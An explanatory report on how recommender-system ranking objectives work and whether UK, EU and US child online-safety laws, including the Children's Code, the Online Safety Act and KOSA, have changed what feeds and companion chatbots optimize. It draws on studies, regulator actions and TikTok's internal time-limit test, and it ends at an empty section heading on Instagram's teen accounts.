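# Do design codes and duty-of-care laws change what recommender systems and companion chatbots optimize?

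## What these systems optimize and how a law can reach it

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user of an online service sees, usually by predicting how that user will respond. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that sustains a personal, friendly or romantic relationship with its user. Companies that offer these products closely track engagement, meaning time spent, clicks, replies and return visits.

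Since 2021, governments in Europe and the United States have tried to limit products built to hold attention, mostly to protect minors. Some wrote design codes, which are binding standards for how a company builds a service rather than what content it may carry. Some imposed a duty of care, which legally requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Others restricted personalized feeds, and the newest laws cover companion chatbots.

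All of these laws face the same difficulty. Each system has an objective, the quantity its developers train or tune it to increase, which people outside the company can rarely see. A company can remove autoplay, hide like counts and silence notifications at night without changing the objective. To tell whether each law changed the objective or only the features around it, readers need to know something about how a feed is ordered.

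### How a feed gets its order

The software first gathers a few hundred or a few thousand posts that it could show, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. It then predicts what the user would do on seeing each one. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). According to a 2021 account cited in that paper, TikTok predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

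Next the software multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results, and sorts the posts by their totals. Here is an invented example with three predictions:

Score = P(long watch) + 2 × P(comment) + w × P(user calls it worth their time)

P means probability. The weight of 2 means the company values one expected comment as much as two expected long watches. The last term is a prediction of how the user would answer a survey question, and w is the weight the company gives it.

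| | P(long watch) | P(comment) | P(worth their time) | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Post B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 |

When w is 0, post A scores 0.80 and post B scores 0.50, but B ranks first once w passes 0.6, and at w = 1 it leads by 1.20 to 1.00. If a law makes the company switch off autoplay while w is 0, users may well watch less, which could be a benefit. But the law leaves w at 0, so A still ranks above B.

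Companies choose the weights largely through experiments. In an A/B test, a company splits its users at random, gives each group a different set of weights, and keeps whichever set does best on some measure of use. Milli and colleagues describe platforms using such tests to find the ranking that retains the most users. The objective is therefore found in both the formula and the measure the company uses to choose it. A company could add the survey term in January, find in March that users given w = 1 open the app less often, and put w back to 0 without anyone having decided that users' opinions don't matter. A law that changed the formula but not the measure might not have a lasting effect.

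### What people engage with and what they say they want

The survey term is useful only if people sometimes engage with things they don't value. Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American adults who used the site at least a few times a week. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets picked by Twitter's ranking, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, as a reverse-chronological feed would show them. Participants rated all of these tweets, shuffled together, on the emotions the tweets expressed, the emotions they felt reading them, and whether they wanted to see tweets like that.

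People barely preferred the tweets the ranking chose for them, which scored 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones on the "want to see" question. They wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's internal tests, which the researchers cite, had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations overall, and 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24). The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and calmer, reasoning that a company that tests for retention would end up favouring posts that make people glad they came. Readers did report slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

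The team then built a third feed by re-sorting each person's roughly twenty tweets according to that person's own answers. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and most of the hostility removed was aimed at the reader's own side. Raising w therefore has side effects too, although a variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem.

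I would lean on this study for one claim only, that ranking by engagement and ranking by stated preference put different posts on top.

It provides much less evidence about whether anyone would be better off. The third feed was a simulation on a tiny pool of tweets, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already picked, and nobody used it for as long as a week. The participants were all adults. Milli and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Andrew Guess and others, which found no significant effect of ranking on how people felt about the other political side over periods of up to three months. Any survey term is also hard to train because most users never answer surveys, so engagement remains the main target.

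A developer can tune a chatbot in much the same way, using candidate replies instead of posts and, instead of watch time, the predicted chance that the user gives a thumbs-up or returns the next day. Replies that earn good ratings or return visits become more common, regardless of why they worked. Unlike a feed, which a company can always sort by date, a chatbot has no neutral chronological order to fall back on, and this difference matters for the law.

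### Where a law can intervene

Legislators have five main levers, and each acts on a different part of the machinery.

A law can limit the data a system uses. Profiling means using personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour. A company that is barred from profiling a viewer cannot work out that she has a 0.60 chance of watching post A to the end, but it can still use the average for everybody. Cooley's law firm comparison, *Comprehensive online safety legislation comes to the US* (2026), reports that the EU's Digital Services Act makes very large services offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and that the result is often either a chronological feed or a popular one. The popular feed still ranks posts by other people's engagement, while the chronological feed uses no score.

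Laws can ban a feature such as autoplay or set its default, the setting that applies unless the user or a parent changes it. Defaults generally protect children more than end-user tools do, because those tools work only if somebody finds them and turns them on. Neither defaults nor tools require changing the system's weights.

Design codes and duty-of-care laws can require risk assessments and audits. If a company has to write down how its ranking might harm teenagers, regulators can read that assessment, which has some use when the ranking's objective is otherwise hidden. The assessment changes the ranking only if another rule requires the company to act on it. The Digital Services Act has such a rule, which Cooley summarizes as a duty to put reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures in place.

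Lawmakers can impose a duty of care, which covers any design decision that foreseeably causes harm, including the choice of weights. Because the duty is so broad, it may not change what a system optimizes. A company might meet it by changing those weights, or it might add a bedtime reminder and argue that this was reasonable.

A law can also forbid a design goal outright, for instance by making it unlawful to tune a chatbot so that users become emotionally dependent on it. This is the most direct way to regulate what a system optimizes, but it is hard to enforce because the enforcer has to prove what the company was aiming at. A company can also give up the forbidden goal on paper while it continues to tune for return visits, which may have much the same effect.

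### The duty of care, from Britain to Congress

The statutory duty of care for online services began with Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former government adviser who had helped create Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. They sketched the idea on a sandwich packet, according to the University of Essex's *Tackling online harms*, and published it in a series of blog posts for the Carnegie UK Trust, a charity, starting in February 2018. Their proposal was a response to abuse, especially of women in public life, and had little to do with compulsive scrolling.

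Woods and Perrin (2019), in *Online harm reduction*, brought the earlier posts together and compared a social media company to the owner of a building or an employer, whom British law had long required to look after the people on the premises. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 sets an outcome and lets employers decide how to achieve it, overseen by a regulator, rather than listing every dangerous machine. Woods and Perrin argued that the same approach could work online because everything that happens on a platform follows from corporate decisions about software, terms of service and staffing. They wanted the law to regulate the system and leave individual pieces of content alone.

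Woods and Perrin borrowed their enforcement method from pollution control. The regulator and the company agree on a test for some harm and run it. The company spends money to reduce the harm, then they test again, and they repeat this until the number falls or the regulator imposes sanctions. This design suits ranking systems rather well because it adds a measure of harm to weigh against the company's own measure of use. Woods and Perrin also relied on the precautionary principle, under which a regulator may act on good but inconclusive evidence. Their proposal would protect adults as well as children, including people who did not use the service, but it gave individuals no right to sue.

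The British government adopted the approach in a 2019 policy paper, as the Carnegie UK Trust recounts, and it led to the Online Safety Act of 2023.

The closest counterpart in the United States is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a federal bill that senators first introduced in 2022. Cooley describes the bill as borrowing from British, European and Australian law. The evidence for this is that the provisions are similar, but American negligence law has its own duty of care, so the similarity does not prove that the bill's drafters worked from Woods and Perrin's paper.

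Under the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act*, as introduced in 2025, platforms would have to take reasonable care over every "design feature" they build, so as to prevent listed harms to people under 17. These harms include eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, sexual exploitation, and depression or anxiety related to compulsive usage. The duty would apply where a reasonable person would agree that the platform could foresee the harm and that the feature contributed to it.

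Two definitions bring this duty unusually close to what the system optimizes. "Design feature" covers anything that increases the time minors spend on a platform or how often they visit, and expressly includes recommendation systems built on personal data. The list of harms includes patterns of use that indicate compulsive usage, which the drafters define as persistent and repetitive use that significantly affects sleep, learning, socializing or another major life activity. If a company tuned a ranking formula to maximize minors' watch time, the formula could therefore count as a design feature and the watching itself as a listed harm. An enforcer would still have to persuade a court that reasonable care required changing the formula's weights rather than, say, offering a better time-limit tool.

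The same bill also contains more ordinary measures. For users they know to be minors, platforms would have to set default limits on infinite scroll, autoplay and rewards for time spent, and offer the option to switch from personalized recommendations to a chronological feed. It is unclear which feed a minor would see first. The option to opt out suggests that personalization starts switched on, but the bill also sets every safeguard to the most protective level by default. With the numbers in the example above, a 14-year-old would get post A if personalization starts on and the newest post if it starts off.

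Free speech concerns have been the bill's main obstacle. A platform that fears liability for eating disorders might bury lawful posts about them, including those from people who are recovering. The drafters tried to prevent this by specifying that platforms need not stop minors from deliberately searching for anything and that officials may not enforce the duty based on users' viewpoints. Some civil liberties groups still argue that the duty might violate the First Amendment. The Senate passed an earlier version by 91 to 3 on 30 July 2024 (Pecorin and Schulze, 2024, *Senate overwhelmingly passes package of bills aimed at protecting kids and teens*). That version died in the House over free speech concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Despite Critic's Warnings, Kids Online Safety Act Advances to Senate*.

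On 29 June 2026, the House voted 267 to 117 to pass the KIDS Act, a package that contains a version of KOSA without the duty of care (Axios, *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) compares the House and Senate texts. The House version would require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, and financial deception. Compulsive usage appears only among the safeguards, which would require platforms to limit features that encourage it and to let minors opt out of personalized recommendations. The House thus kept the provisions that regulate features but dropped the duty of care, the one provision that could affect the weights.

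The Senate sponsors, Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026), objected in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* that the bill would preserve the status quo without a duty of care. On 5 August, the Senate Commerce Committee sent the full Senate an amended KOSA that included the duty. On 17 November, senators still hoped to pass online safety measures through the annual defense policy bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Each chamber has approved a version of KOSA, but in different Congresses and with different text.

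Even the Senate text would do little about companion chatbots. It covers social platforms, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming, and it defines an online platform by its community forum for user-generated content. A private conversation with a chatbot does not easily fit that definition. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists separate chatbot bills that members approved on the same day.

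### Five kinds of evidence

Claims that a law "worked" can mean quite different things, and companies, regulators and campaigners tend to slide from one meaning to another. It helps to keep five kinds of evidence apart:

1. **A company announced a change.** A press release or a help page is enough to establish this.
2. **Someone found the change in the product.** A tester opened a teenager's account and the setting was there and worked. This is a real hurdle: the Congressional Research Service cites a study in which some platforms' child safety features did not function as described.
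3. **The change altered exposure or use.** Minors saw different posts, got fewer messages from strangers, or spent less time in the app.
4. **The objective changed.** The company now trains or tunes the system to increase something else, or gives the old target less weight.
5. **Children were better off.** They slept more, say, or had fewer symptoms of depression, and a fair comparison ties the improvement to the change.

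None of these guarantees the next. A default time limit can reduce use without changing the ranking formula, and a company could overhaul its formula without measurably improving children's sleep. Evidence about the objective is the scarcest, because an outsider who notices a different feed cannot tell whether the company changed the weights, the pool of candidate items or the data behind the predictions. Finding out usually requires internal documents, published ranking code, or a regulator or court with the power to demand them.

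## Britain's Children's Code and Online Safety Act: what companies changed

Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, was the first of the design codes. Children and Screens, an American research organization, credits Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, with the idea. The Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, to write the code, and companies had until September 2021 to comply.

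### What the Code asks of a feed

The Code is based on data protection law, so it governs what companies do with children's personal data. It applies to apps, games, social networks and other online services that under-18s are likely to use, including services built for adults. The ICO and the courts must take the Code into account when they decide whether a company has broken the UK General Data Protection Regulation, though ignoring one of the standards does not in itself break the law. Breaches of the regulation carry fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

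The Code's 15 standards cover the best interests of the child, data protection impact assessments, age-appropriate application, transparency, detrimental use of data, policies and community standards, default settings, data minimisation, data sharing, geolocation, parental controls, profiling, nudge techniques, connected toys and devices, and online tools for exercising data rights. Five of these matter most for a feed.

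Standard 1 makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration in the design of a service. Companies may still pursue profit, but the ICO thinks commercial interests will rarely outweigh a child's right to privacy. Standard 5, on detrimental use of data, bars companies from using children's data in ways that research has shown to harm their wellbeing, or that go against government advice or industry codes. For products that hold attention, the ICO's guidance on this standard is that companies should not use personal data to reward children for staying, should avoid autoplay that runs on personal data, and should provide pause buttons.

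This is the closest the Code comes to addressing what a system optimizes. A company that tunes a ranking formula on children's data to increase their watch time is using that data to keep them watching, so the ICO could argue that standard 5 covers the formula. But the ICO's examples are all product features, not ranking weights.

Standard 7 of the Children's Code requires "high privacy" settings by default unless the company can show a compelling reason for something else. Standard 12 requires companies to switch profiling off by default, with much the same exception. If profiling is on, they must protect children from its harmful effects, such as being shown posts that damage their health.

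Companies did not turn off personalized feeds for British teenagers in 2021, although standard 12, read literally, would have required it. In 2026 the government was still planning to make companies turn them off by default for 16- and 17-year-olds. The standard's "compelling reason" exception gives companies some leeway. In the ICO's view, they also need not offer a setting for profiling that is essential to the service a child has chosen, so a video company can argue that the personalized feed is the service the child chose.

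Standard 13 forbids nudges that lead children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their privacy protections. It does not cover designs that only nudge a child to keep scrolling, so the code's limits on how services hold children's attention come mostly from standard 5.

### Three counts of company changes

Children and Screens counted 91 product and policy changes on YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, Amazon Marketplace and Google Search after the Code was introduced. It sorted them into age-appropriate design, time management, privacy and data management, and youth safety and wellbeing. Some of the changes may have had causes other than the Code.

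Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, made a larger count. For *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024), he went through the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap and logged every change to children's privacy or safety that the companies had announced between 2017 and early 2024. He also wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed. Eight replied, none of them fully.

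The search of the websites produced 128 changes, of which Meta made 61, TikTok 31, Google 25 and Snap 11. Wood sorted them by how they protect a child:

| Type of change | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| By default | 63 | Accounts private from the start |
| Tools | 37 | Parental controls |
| Information | 21 | Screen-time reminders |
| Support | 7 | Ways to report a problem |

The four companies announced 42 of the changes in 2021, more than in any other year. The changes to default settings are stronger evidence of the Code's effect, because their timing is hard to explain without it. The companies made only 12 of these in the four years before 2021 and 25 in 2021, 21 of them in the summer or early autumn, around the Code's September deadline.

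The companies did not offer that explanation. Wood found only five references to any law in their announcements, four to the EU's Digital Services Act and one to an EU directive on broadcasting and video. No announcement mentioned the Code. Wood suggests that companies have little reason to praise a regulation, since praise might encourage legislators to pass more.

Some of the people behind this evidence also helped shape the policy. Wood spent years at the ICO, and the research centre that commissioned the study is a joint project of the London School of Economics and the 5Rights Foundation, a campaign group that Kidron founded and chairs. Wood acknowledges the method's weaknesses, but nobody without a stake in the Code has produced a count on this scale.

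### How many changes touched ranking

Neither Wood nor Children and Screens made ranking a category of its own. Wood does describe nine default changes specifically enough to sort.

Four of the changes concern privacy and contact. Instagram made new accounts for under-16s private in July 2021, and in January 2024 Meta stopped people from messaging teenagers on Instagram unless they were already connected. Google permanently turned off location history for under-18s. All four companies stopped using profiling to target advertisements at children.

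Two other changes, both by Google, restrict content without clearly affecting the order of a feed. Google set age limits on some material about eating disorders and added safeguards on what its chatbot Bard would tell teenagers.

The remaining three affect recommendations. In 2022, TikTok announced systems to keep videos with mature themes away from children. Snap began requiring more mutual friends before suggesting a child's account to someone. For teenagers, YouTube limited repeated recommendations of videos on certain topics, such as those that idealize particular body weights.

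Three of the nine changes affect a recommender system, and only YouTube's clearly alters the sequence of videos a teenager gets. YouTube described a limit on its ranking rather than a new target for it. A teenager who has just watched a video about body weight may not get a second, but the video shown instead can still be the one with the highest predicted watch time.

Time management is not among the nine, although Wood lists autoplay among the defaults that companies changed and counts screen-time reminders as information. Wood classifies the option to use a chronological feed, which does replace the scoring formula, as a tool.

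Companies made most of their changes to recommender systems in 2022 and 2023, when the Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act were approaching, and Wood thinks those two laws may have been the main cause. The changes were meant only to stop the systems from promoting harmful content. In the Code's own peak year for changes, companies mostly changed other settings.

### The turn to parental controls

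In the 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children’s digital lives* (2026), Wood repeated the exercise for 2024 to 2026 across 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots, and found 108 changes. Wood used a similar method, sending requests to companies and searching press releases, blogs and policy pages. Only five companies replied this time, and several large ones said they lacked the resources.

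At Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, tools had overtaken defaults as the most common kind of change, and parental controls were the most common tool. Wood objects that this moves the responsibility for safety onto the child. The earlier study cited evidence that few families use parental controls and that the controls do not work especially well. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) notes that there is still little independently audited evidence on them.

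On the other platforms, by contrast, changes to default settings remained the most common, mainly because many had introduced age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. Posos Devrani (2026) suggests in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* that newer companies are now doing what the big four did years ago, while the big four focus on changes that are easy to announce and hard to verify.

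Part of the shift has a more innocent explanation. Wood counts changes, so a company that made teenagers' accounts private in 2021 adds nothing to the count by keeping them private in 2025. A company that has already introduced many new defaults also has fewer left to add. However, the big four still had defaults left to change, because personalized feeds were still on.

The counts have other weaknesses that make it hard to credit a particular law. Companies chose what to announce, and Wood's team heard privately about some major changes that never became public. A new button and a redesigned service each count as one change. The Code and the two later Acts overlapped, so a change in 2023 could be a response to any of them, or to bad publicity.

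The counts also lack a comparison group. To isolate the Code's effect, a researcher would want to see what the same companies did for children in a country without such a law, but it is often unclear which countries an announcement covers. The counts are evidence that companies announced changes, but they seldom show that the changes worked as described and provide no evidence of what the ranking systems were trained to increase.

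### The Online Safety Act's duties

The Online Safety Act of 2023, which grew out of Woods and Perrin's proposal, focuses on content rather than data. Ofcom enforces the Act's duties to protect children, which took effect on 25 July 2025. Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok’s compliance with duties to protect children* (2026) sets out the main duties, in section 12, which apply to platforms that children are likely to use.

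A platform must use proportionate systems and processes to prevent children of any age from encountering "primary priority content", which covers pornography and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It must also protect children in at-risk age groups from other harmful material, such as bullying, violent or hateful posts and dangerous challenges. The platform needs highly effective age checks to keep children away from primary priority content, unless its terms ban that content for everyone. Adults have to pass those checks too.

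The Online Safety Act's two lists of content harmful to children don't include compulsive use. When companies assess risks to children, the Act requires them to consider features that affect how much children use a service, and it gives autoplay as an example. Companies therefore have to consider time spent, but mainly because more time may expose a child to more harm. Section 12 doesn't directly require them to stop tuning feeds for watch time.

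Ofcom's Protection of Children Codes set out practical measures for meeting the duties. Platforms with the relevant risks should keep anything that looks like primary priority content out of children's recommendations, and give other harmful content little or no prominence. Large platforms should also let children indicate what they want to see less of, and should adjust their feeds accordingly.

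Suppose that post A in the earlier example, which ranked first with a score of 0.80, promotes extreme dieting. Under Ofcom's measures, the software should remove A before it sorts the rest, which puts B on top even while w is 0. This better protects the child from A, but the harmless posts are still sorted by how likely the child is to watch and comment, so a feed could satisfy these measures and be as hard to stop using as before.

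### When following the code is enough

A company may adopt Ofcom's recommended measures or use effective alternatives. Adopting the measures is safer, because section 49(1) of the Act treats a company that follows them as having met the corresponding duty.

Posos Devrani, a communications scholar at the Turkish-German University in Istanbul, wants Parliament to repeal the rule that meeting the codes counts as meeting the duty. She argues that under this rule codes "become ceilings rather than floors" and that companies concentrate on whatever is easiest to document. Wood's 2026 study also recommends removing the rule, and requiring independent certification and the regulator's approval before high-risk features reach children.

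The shift to parental controls is weak evidence for this. Wood's second study covers changes from 2024 onward, but the children's duties did not take effect until July 2025, so much of the shift may have happened before any company could rely on section 49(1) for those duties.

The rule also has some merit. "Proportionate systems and processes" gives engineers very little guidance, and a company that has built everything Ofcom recommended could reasonably object if Ofcom then fined it for not doing more. Ofcom can raise the standard by amending its codes, without a new Act.

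But section 49(1) breaks the cycle of repeated testing that Woods and Perrin had in mind. It lets a company stop once it has put the recommended measures in place, even if the level of harm has not changed, and that level barely changed in the Act's first year.

### What Ofcom asked for and what it got

On 12 March 2026, Ofcom (2026) wrote to Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. It told them to enforce their minimum ages, tackle grooming, make children's feeds safer and test products rigorously before releasing them to children. It gave them until the end of April to reply.

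The companies made their largest concessions on contact with strangers. Ofcom (2026) reported on 21 May that Snap had agreed to adopt all the recommended measures against grooming. Snap would stop adult strangers from contacting children by default, stop encouraging children to add people they do not know, and introduce age checks over the summer. Roblox, a gaming platform, promised to let parents switch off direct chat for under-16s. Meta said it would hide teenagers' lists of connections on Instagram by default and use AI to detect sexualized conversations between adults and teenagers in direct messages.

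Five of the six services also promised to notify Ofcom whenever they updated their risk assessments ahead of significant changes, which goes beyond what the Act requires. TikTok agreed to do so only where required.

For feeds, Meta offered to extend to Facebook the content settings it already used for teenagers on Instagram, which it models on film ratings. Ofcom called this encouraging but said it was too early to know whether it would reduce harm. TikTok and YouTube did not commit to significant changes, saying their feeds were already safe for children.

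Ofcom disagreed, citing its own surveys. In a four-week period, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds had encountered harmful content, about the same share as before the duties took effect. Of those children, 35% remembered seeing it while scrolling a feed, which is about a quarter of the whole age group. Among secondary-school children who had seen harmful content, 53% said they came across it on TikTok, 36% on YouTube, 34% on Instagram and 31% on Facebook.

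These figures give good reason to doubt that children's feeds became much safer in the Act's first year. They are less useful for ranking platforms, because children will recall more harmful content on an app where they spend more time, even if the rate per hour is the same. They also depend on what children remember and how they interpret what happened. Because the survey question is about harmful content, a platform could reduce its figure to zero without reducing the time children spend scrolling.

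YouTube replied that it provides "industry-leading, age-appropriate" experiences and works with child safety experts, London South East reported. TikTok called it "very disappointing" that Ofcom had not acknowledged its existing and new safety features, and said it would keep investing in them. Ofcom said its May report did not assess whether any of the companies was complying with the Act.

By then Ofcom had sent Meta, TikTok and YouTube legally binding requests for information about how they detect harmful content and keep it from children. It was also considering using, for the first time, its powers to order an independent expert audit and to watch a company's algorithms and age checks working in real time. An audit could establish what a ranking system is tuned to increase if Ofcom chose to ask, but the questions it has described so far are about harmful content.

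On 16 July, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether TikTok had failed to meet its duties under section 12 of the Online Safety Act. One of Ofcom's concerns was age inference, in which software estimates users' ages from their behaviour. Ofcom's research suggested that models like TikTok's may in some cases have failed to identify a significant proportion of children. A 13-year-old whom the software mistakes for an adult would not get any protections in TikTok's children's feed.

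According to *TikTok's child safety measures* (2026), TikTok said it was "confident" that it met its obligations and that its age inference was in line with its major competitors'. Ofcom's director for strategy and research, Kate Davies, replied on BBC radio that age inference is not among the methods Ofcom's guidance accepts as effective. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It expected to spend at least three months gathering and analysing evidence, and promised an update in October.

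Snap has begun to keep its promises, somewhat late. According to a report that accompanies EconoTimes' *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16* (2026), Snap was turning off friend suggestions for under-18s across the UK in November. The age checks it had planned for the summer were due by the end of the year. Friend suggestions also come from a recommender system, so Snap is switching one off for British children.

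Ofcom says that Snap's new protections apply only in the UK, so researchers could make the comparison missing from Wood's counts by measuring how often strangers contact British teenagers and Snapchat users elsewhere, before and after the rollout. Ofcom also plans regular research into the harmful content that platforms serve to children, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital regulation* (2026), which would at least give Britain consistent figures over time.

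### The Information Commissioner's cases

The ICO has the better legal tool for regulating personalized feeds, because the Code covers the data that goes into them. In August 2024 it sent notices to social media companies to ask how their recommender systems used children's data. By March 2025, five platforms had strengthened children's default privacy settings, four had restricted the sharing of location data, and two had limited targeted advertising, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. These changes are worthwhile, but they have little to do with how recommender systems use children's data.

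The ICO then opened an investigation into how TikTok uses the personal information of 13- to 17-year-olds in Britain to make recommendations and fill their feeds (ICO, 2025). John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, said the inquiry would consider whether TikTok's practices could lead to children spending "more time than is healthy" on the platform, according to the BBC's *TikTok investigated over use of children's data*. TikTok told the BBC that its recommender systems operated under "strict and comprehensive measures" to protect teenagers' privacy and safety.

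The ICO's TikTok case comes closest of the British cases to examining what a recommender system optimizes. To decide whether TikTok's use of data keeps teenagers watching for too long, the ICO would have to look at what TikTok predicts about them and how it uses those predictions. In December 2025, the ICO also asked Meta for information about Instagram's recommender system. In March 2026, it said it remained concerned about recommendations that lead children to harmful content or increase "the risk of addiction to platforms" (ICO, 2026). It has not yet announced a finding against either company.

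The ICO has fined companies for simpler failures, namely not keeping young children out or not handling their data lawfully. On 24 February 2026, it fined Reddit £14.47 million. Reddit's rules barred under-13s, but the company lacked proper age checks to enforce them, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Earlier that month, the ICO had fined MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur.

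TikTok has been contesting a £12.7 million fine since 2023, when the ICO found that it had unlawfully processed the data of children under 13. The company argued, among other things, that the ICO had no power to impose the penalty. Monckton Chambers' *Information Commissioner secures significant victory against TikTok* (2026) reported in August that the Upper Tribunal had ruled for the ICO on that preliminary issue. It took more than three years to get a ruling on whether the ICO could issue the fine, and an order to change a ranking formula would probably be contested for at least as long.

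### The consultation on addictive features

The British government took up persuasive design in 2026 with a public consultation from March to May. Meanwhile, it asked Parliament for powers to restrict addictive features by regulation, to avoid waiting years for a new Act, according to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament. Parliament granted the powers in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026.

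More than 116,000 people responded to the consultation. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the response by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports that 81% of those who answered the full-length version called infinite scroll particularly persuasive, 78% said so of personalized recommendations and 70% of autoplay. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures can't be treated as a poll of the public.

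On 15 June the government announced that it would ban social media companies from serving under-16s. In July it added rules for 16- and 17-year-olds. By default, platforms would have to block access between midnight and 6 a.m., silence notifications during those hours, and keep autoplay and personalized feeds off all day. Teenagers could change any of these settings. The July document also promises compulsory breaks for under-18s who use chatbots.

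Turning personalized feeds off by default would go further than anything the Code has achieved in practice. A 16-year-old opening a new account would get a feed that ignored her interests and past behaviour. As under the Digital Services Act, the platform could still fill it with whatever is popular. If she turned personalization on, the platform would rank her feed with the same formula and weights it used before the default was introduced.

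DSIT justified leaving the choice to teenagers by citing their growing independence and research, some of it on a mock platform, in which most people kept protective defaults. But a real platform has an interest in what teenagers choose, and it can remind them every day that their feeds would be better with personalization on. Standard 13 of the Code, which forbids nudging children to weaken their privacy protections, may therefore be important.

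This default may not survive. The government laid the under-16 regulations before Parliament on 8 December. Its press release, *Childhood first* (DCMS, 2026), said that further rules for 16- and 17-year-olds would follow by May 2027. It mentioned overnight curfews and autoplay but not personalized feeds. EconoTimes, however, reported that limits on personalized feeds were still part of the plan.

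The under-16 rules would start on 26 May 2027 if both Houses of Parliament approve them. They would apply to services where users can view other people's content and that either have an infinite feed or combine prominent interaction between users with persuasive features such as visible likes, disappearing stories or recommender algorithms. The government expects the rules to cover YouTube, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, Facebook, X, Reddit and several others.

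Because the tests depend on design, a company could avoid the ban by changing its product. EconoTimes gives the example of a platform that removes its infinite feed and offers a basic, view-only service. Such a platform could apparently keep its recommender system, since recommendations count against a service only when user interaction is also a prominent feature. It could show a 14-year-old twenty videos at a time with a button for the next twenty, choose all of them by predicted watch time, and still fall outside the ban.

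## Tests of time limits, defaults and teen accounts

Companies announced far more changes to the features around their feeds than to how the feeds rank content, and only a few tests show whether those features work. TikTok tested its own time limit and kept the result private until lawsuits by American states exposed it. A whistleblower and academic researchers tested Instagram's safety tools, and Ofcom paid for a trial on a mock video app.

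### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In March 2023, TikTok introduced a default daily limit of 60 minutes for users under 18, but the limit doesn't stop them from using the app. After an hour, TikTok asks whether they are ready to close it and shows a passcode, 1234, that lets them continue. Massachusetts, which is suing TikTok, alleges in its complaint that the only button on the screen reads "Return to TikTok" and that the prompt appears only once a day. Teenagers can also set the limit anywhere from 40 minutes to two hours, or switch it off.

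TikTok measured the effect in an A/B test that March. Teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or 1.4%. The states' lawyers had blacked out these figures, but Kentucky's redactions were faulty, and a radio station could copy and paste the hidden text. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) then reported the figures in *States probed TikTok for years*.

This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from teenagers using the real app, but the published excerpts don't give the test's size, length or margin of error. The average also understates the effect on the teenagers who saw the prompt, because some never reach an hour. If 60% of the teenagers reached an hour, the fall among them would still be only 2.5 minutes.

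TikTok's internal documents about the tool help explain the result. According to Massachusetts, a January 2023 presentation listed three measures of success. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and none was reducing the time teenagers spent on the app. The company planned to revisit the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. A 10% fall would have left the average at about 98 minutes.

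A product manager wrote about the wider set of screen-time tools, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." The tools were meant to contribute to retention and the number of daily users.

TikTok told Allyn and colleagues that the Kentucky complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. It also pointed out that it had introduced the default voluntarily. The states chose these excerpts to win a case, and companies routinely check that a new feature won't hurt the business. But these points explain the choice of passcode less well. Massachusetts alleges that TikTok considered making teenagers create their own code and decided against it partly because that would add "friction". Users in TikTok's research had asked for harder passcodes and a wait before they could resume watching.

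The 10% threshold also affects what the test can show. TikTok had set a similar threshold in 2021 for its screen-time dashboard, a page that shows users how long they have spent in the app. It would accept a drop of at most 5% in minors' time, but the dashboard had no effect on their use. If a company releases only the tools that barely reduce use, tests of those tools provide little evidence about what a stricter limit would do. TikTok considered but rejected a compulsory 15-minute break. Its Chinese sister app, Douyin, limits some minors to 40 minutes a day, and according to internal TikTok documents cited by Massachusetts, Douyin's restrictions helped teenagers control extreme use.

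### Instagram's Teen Accounts

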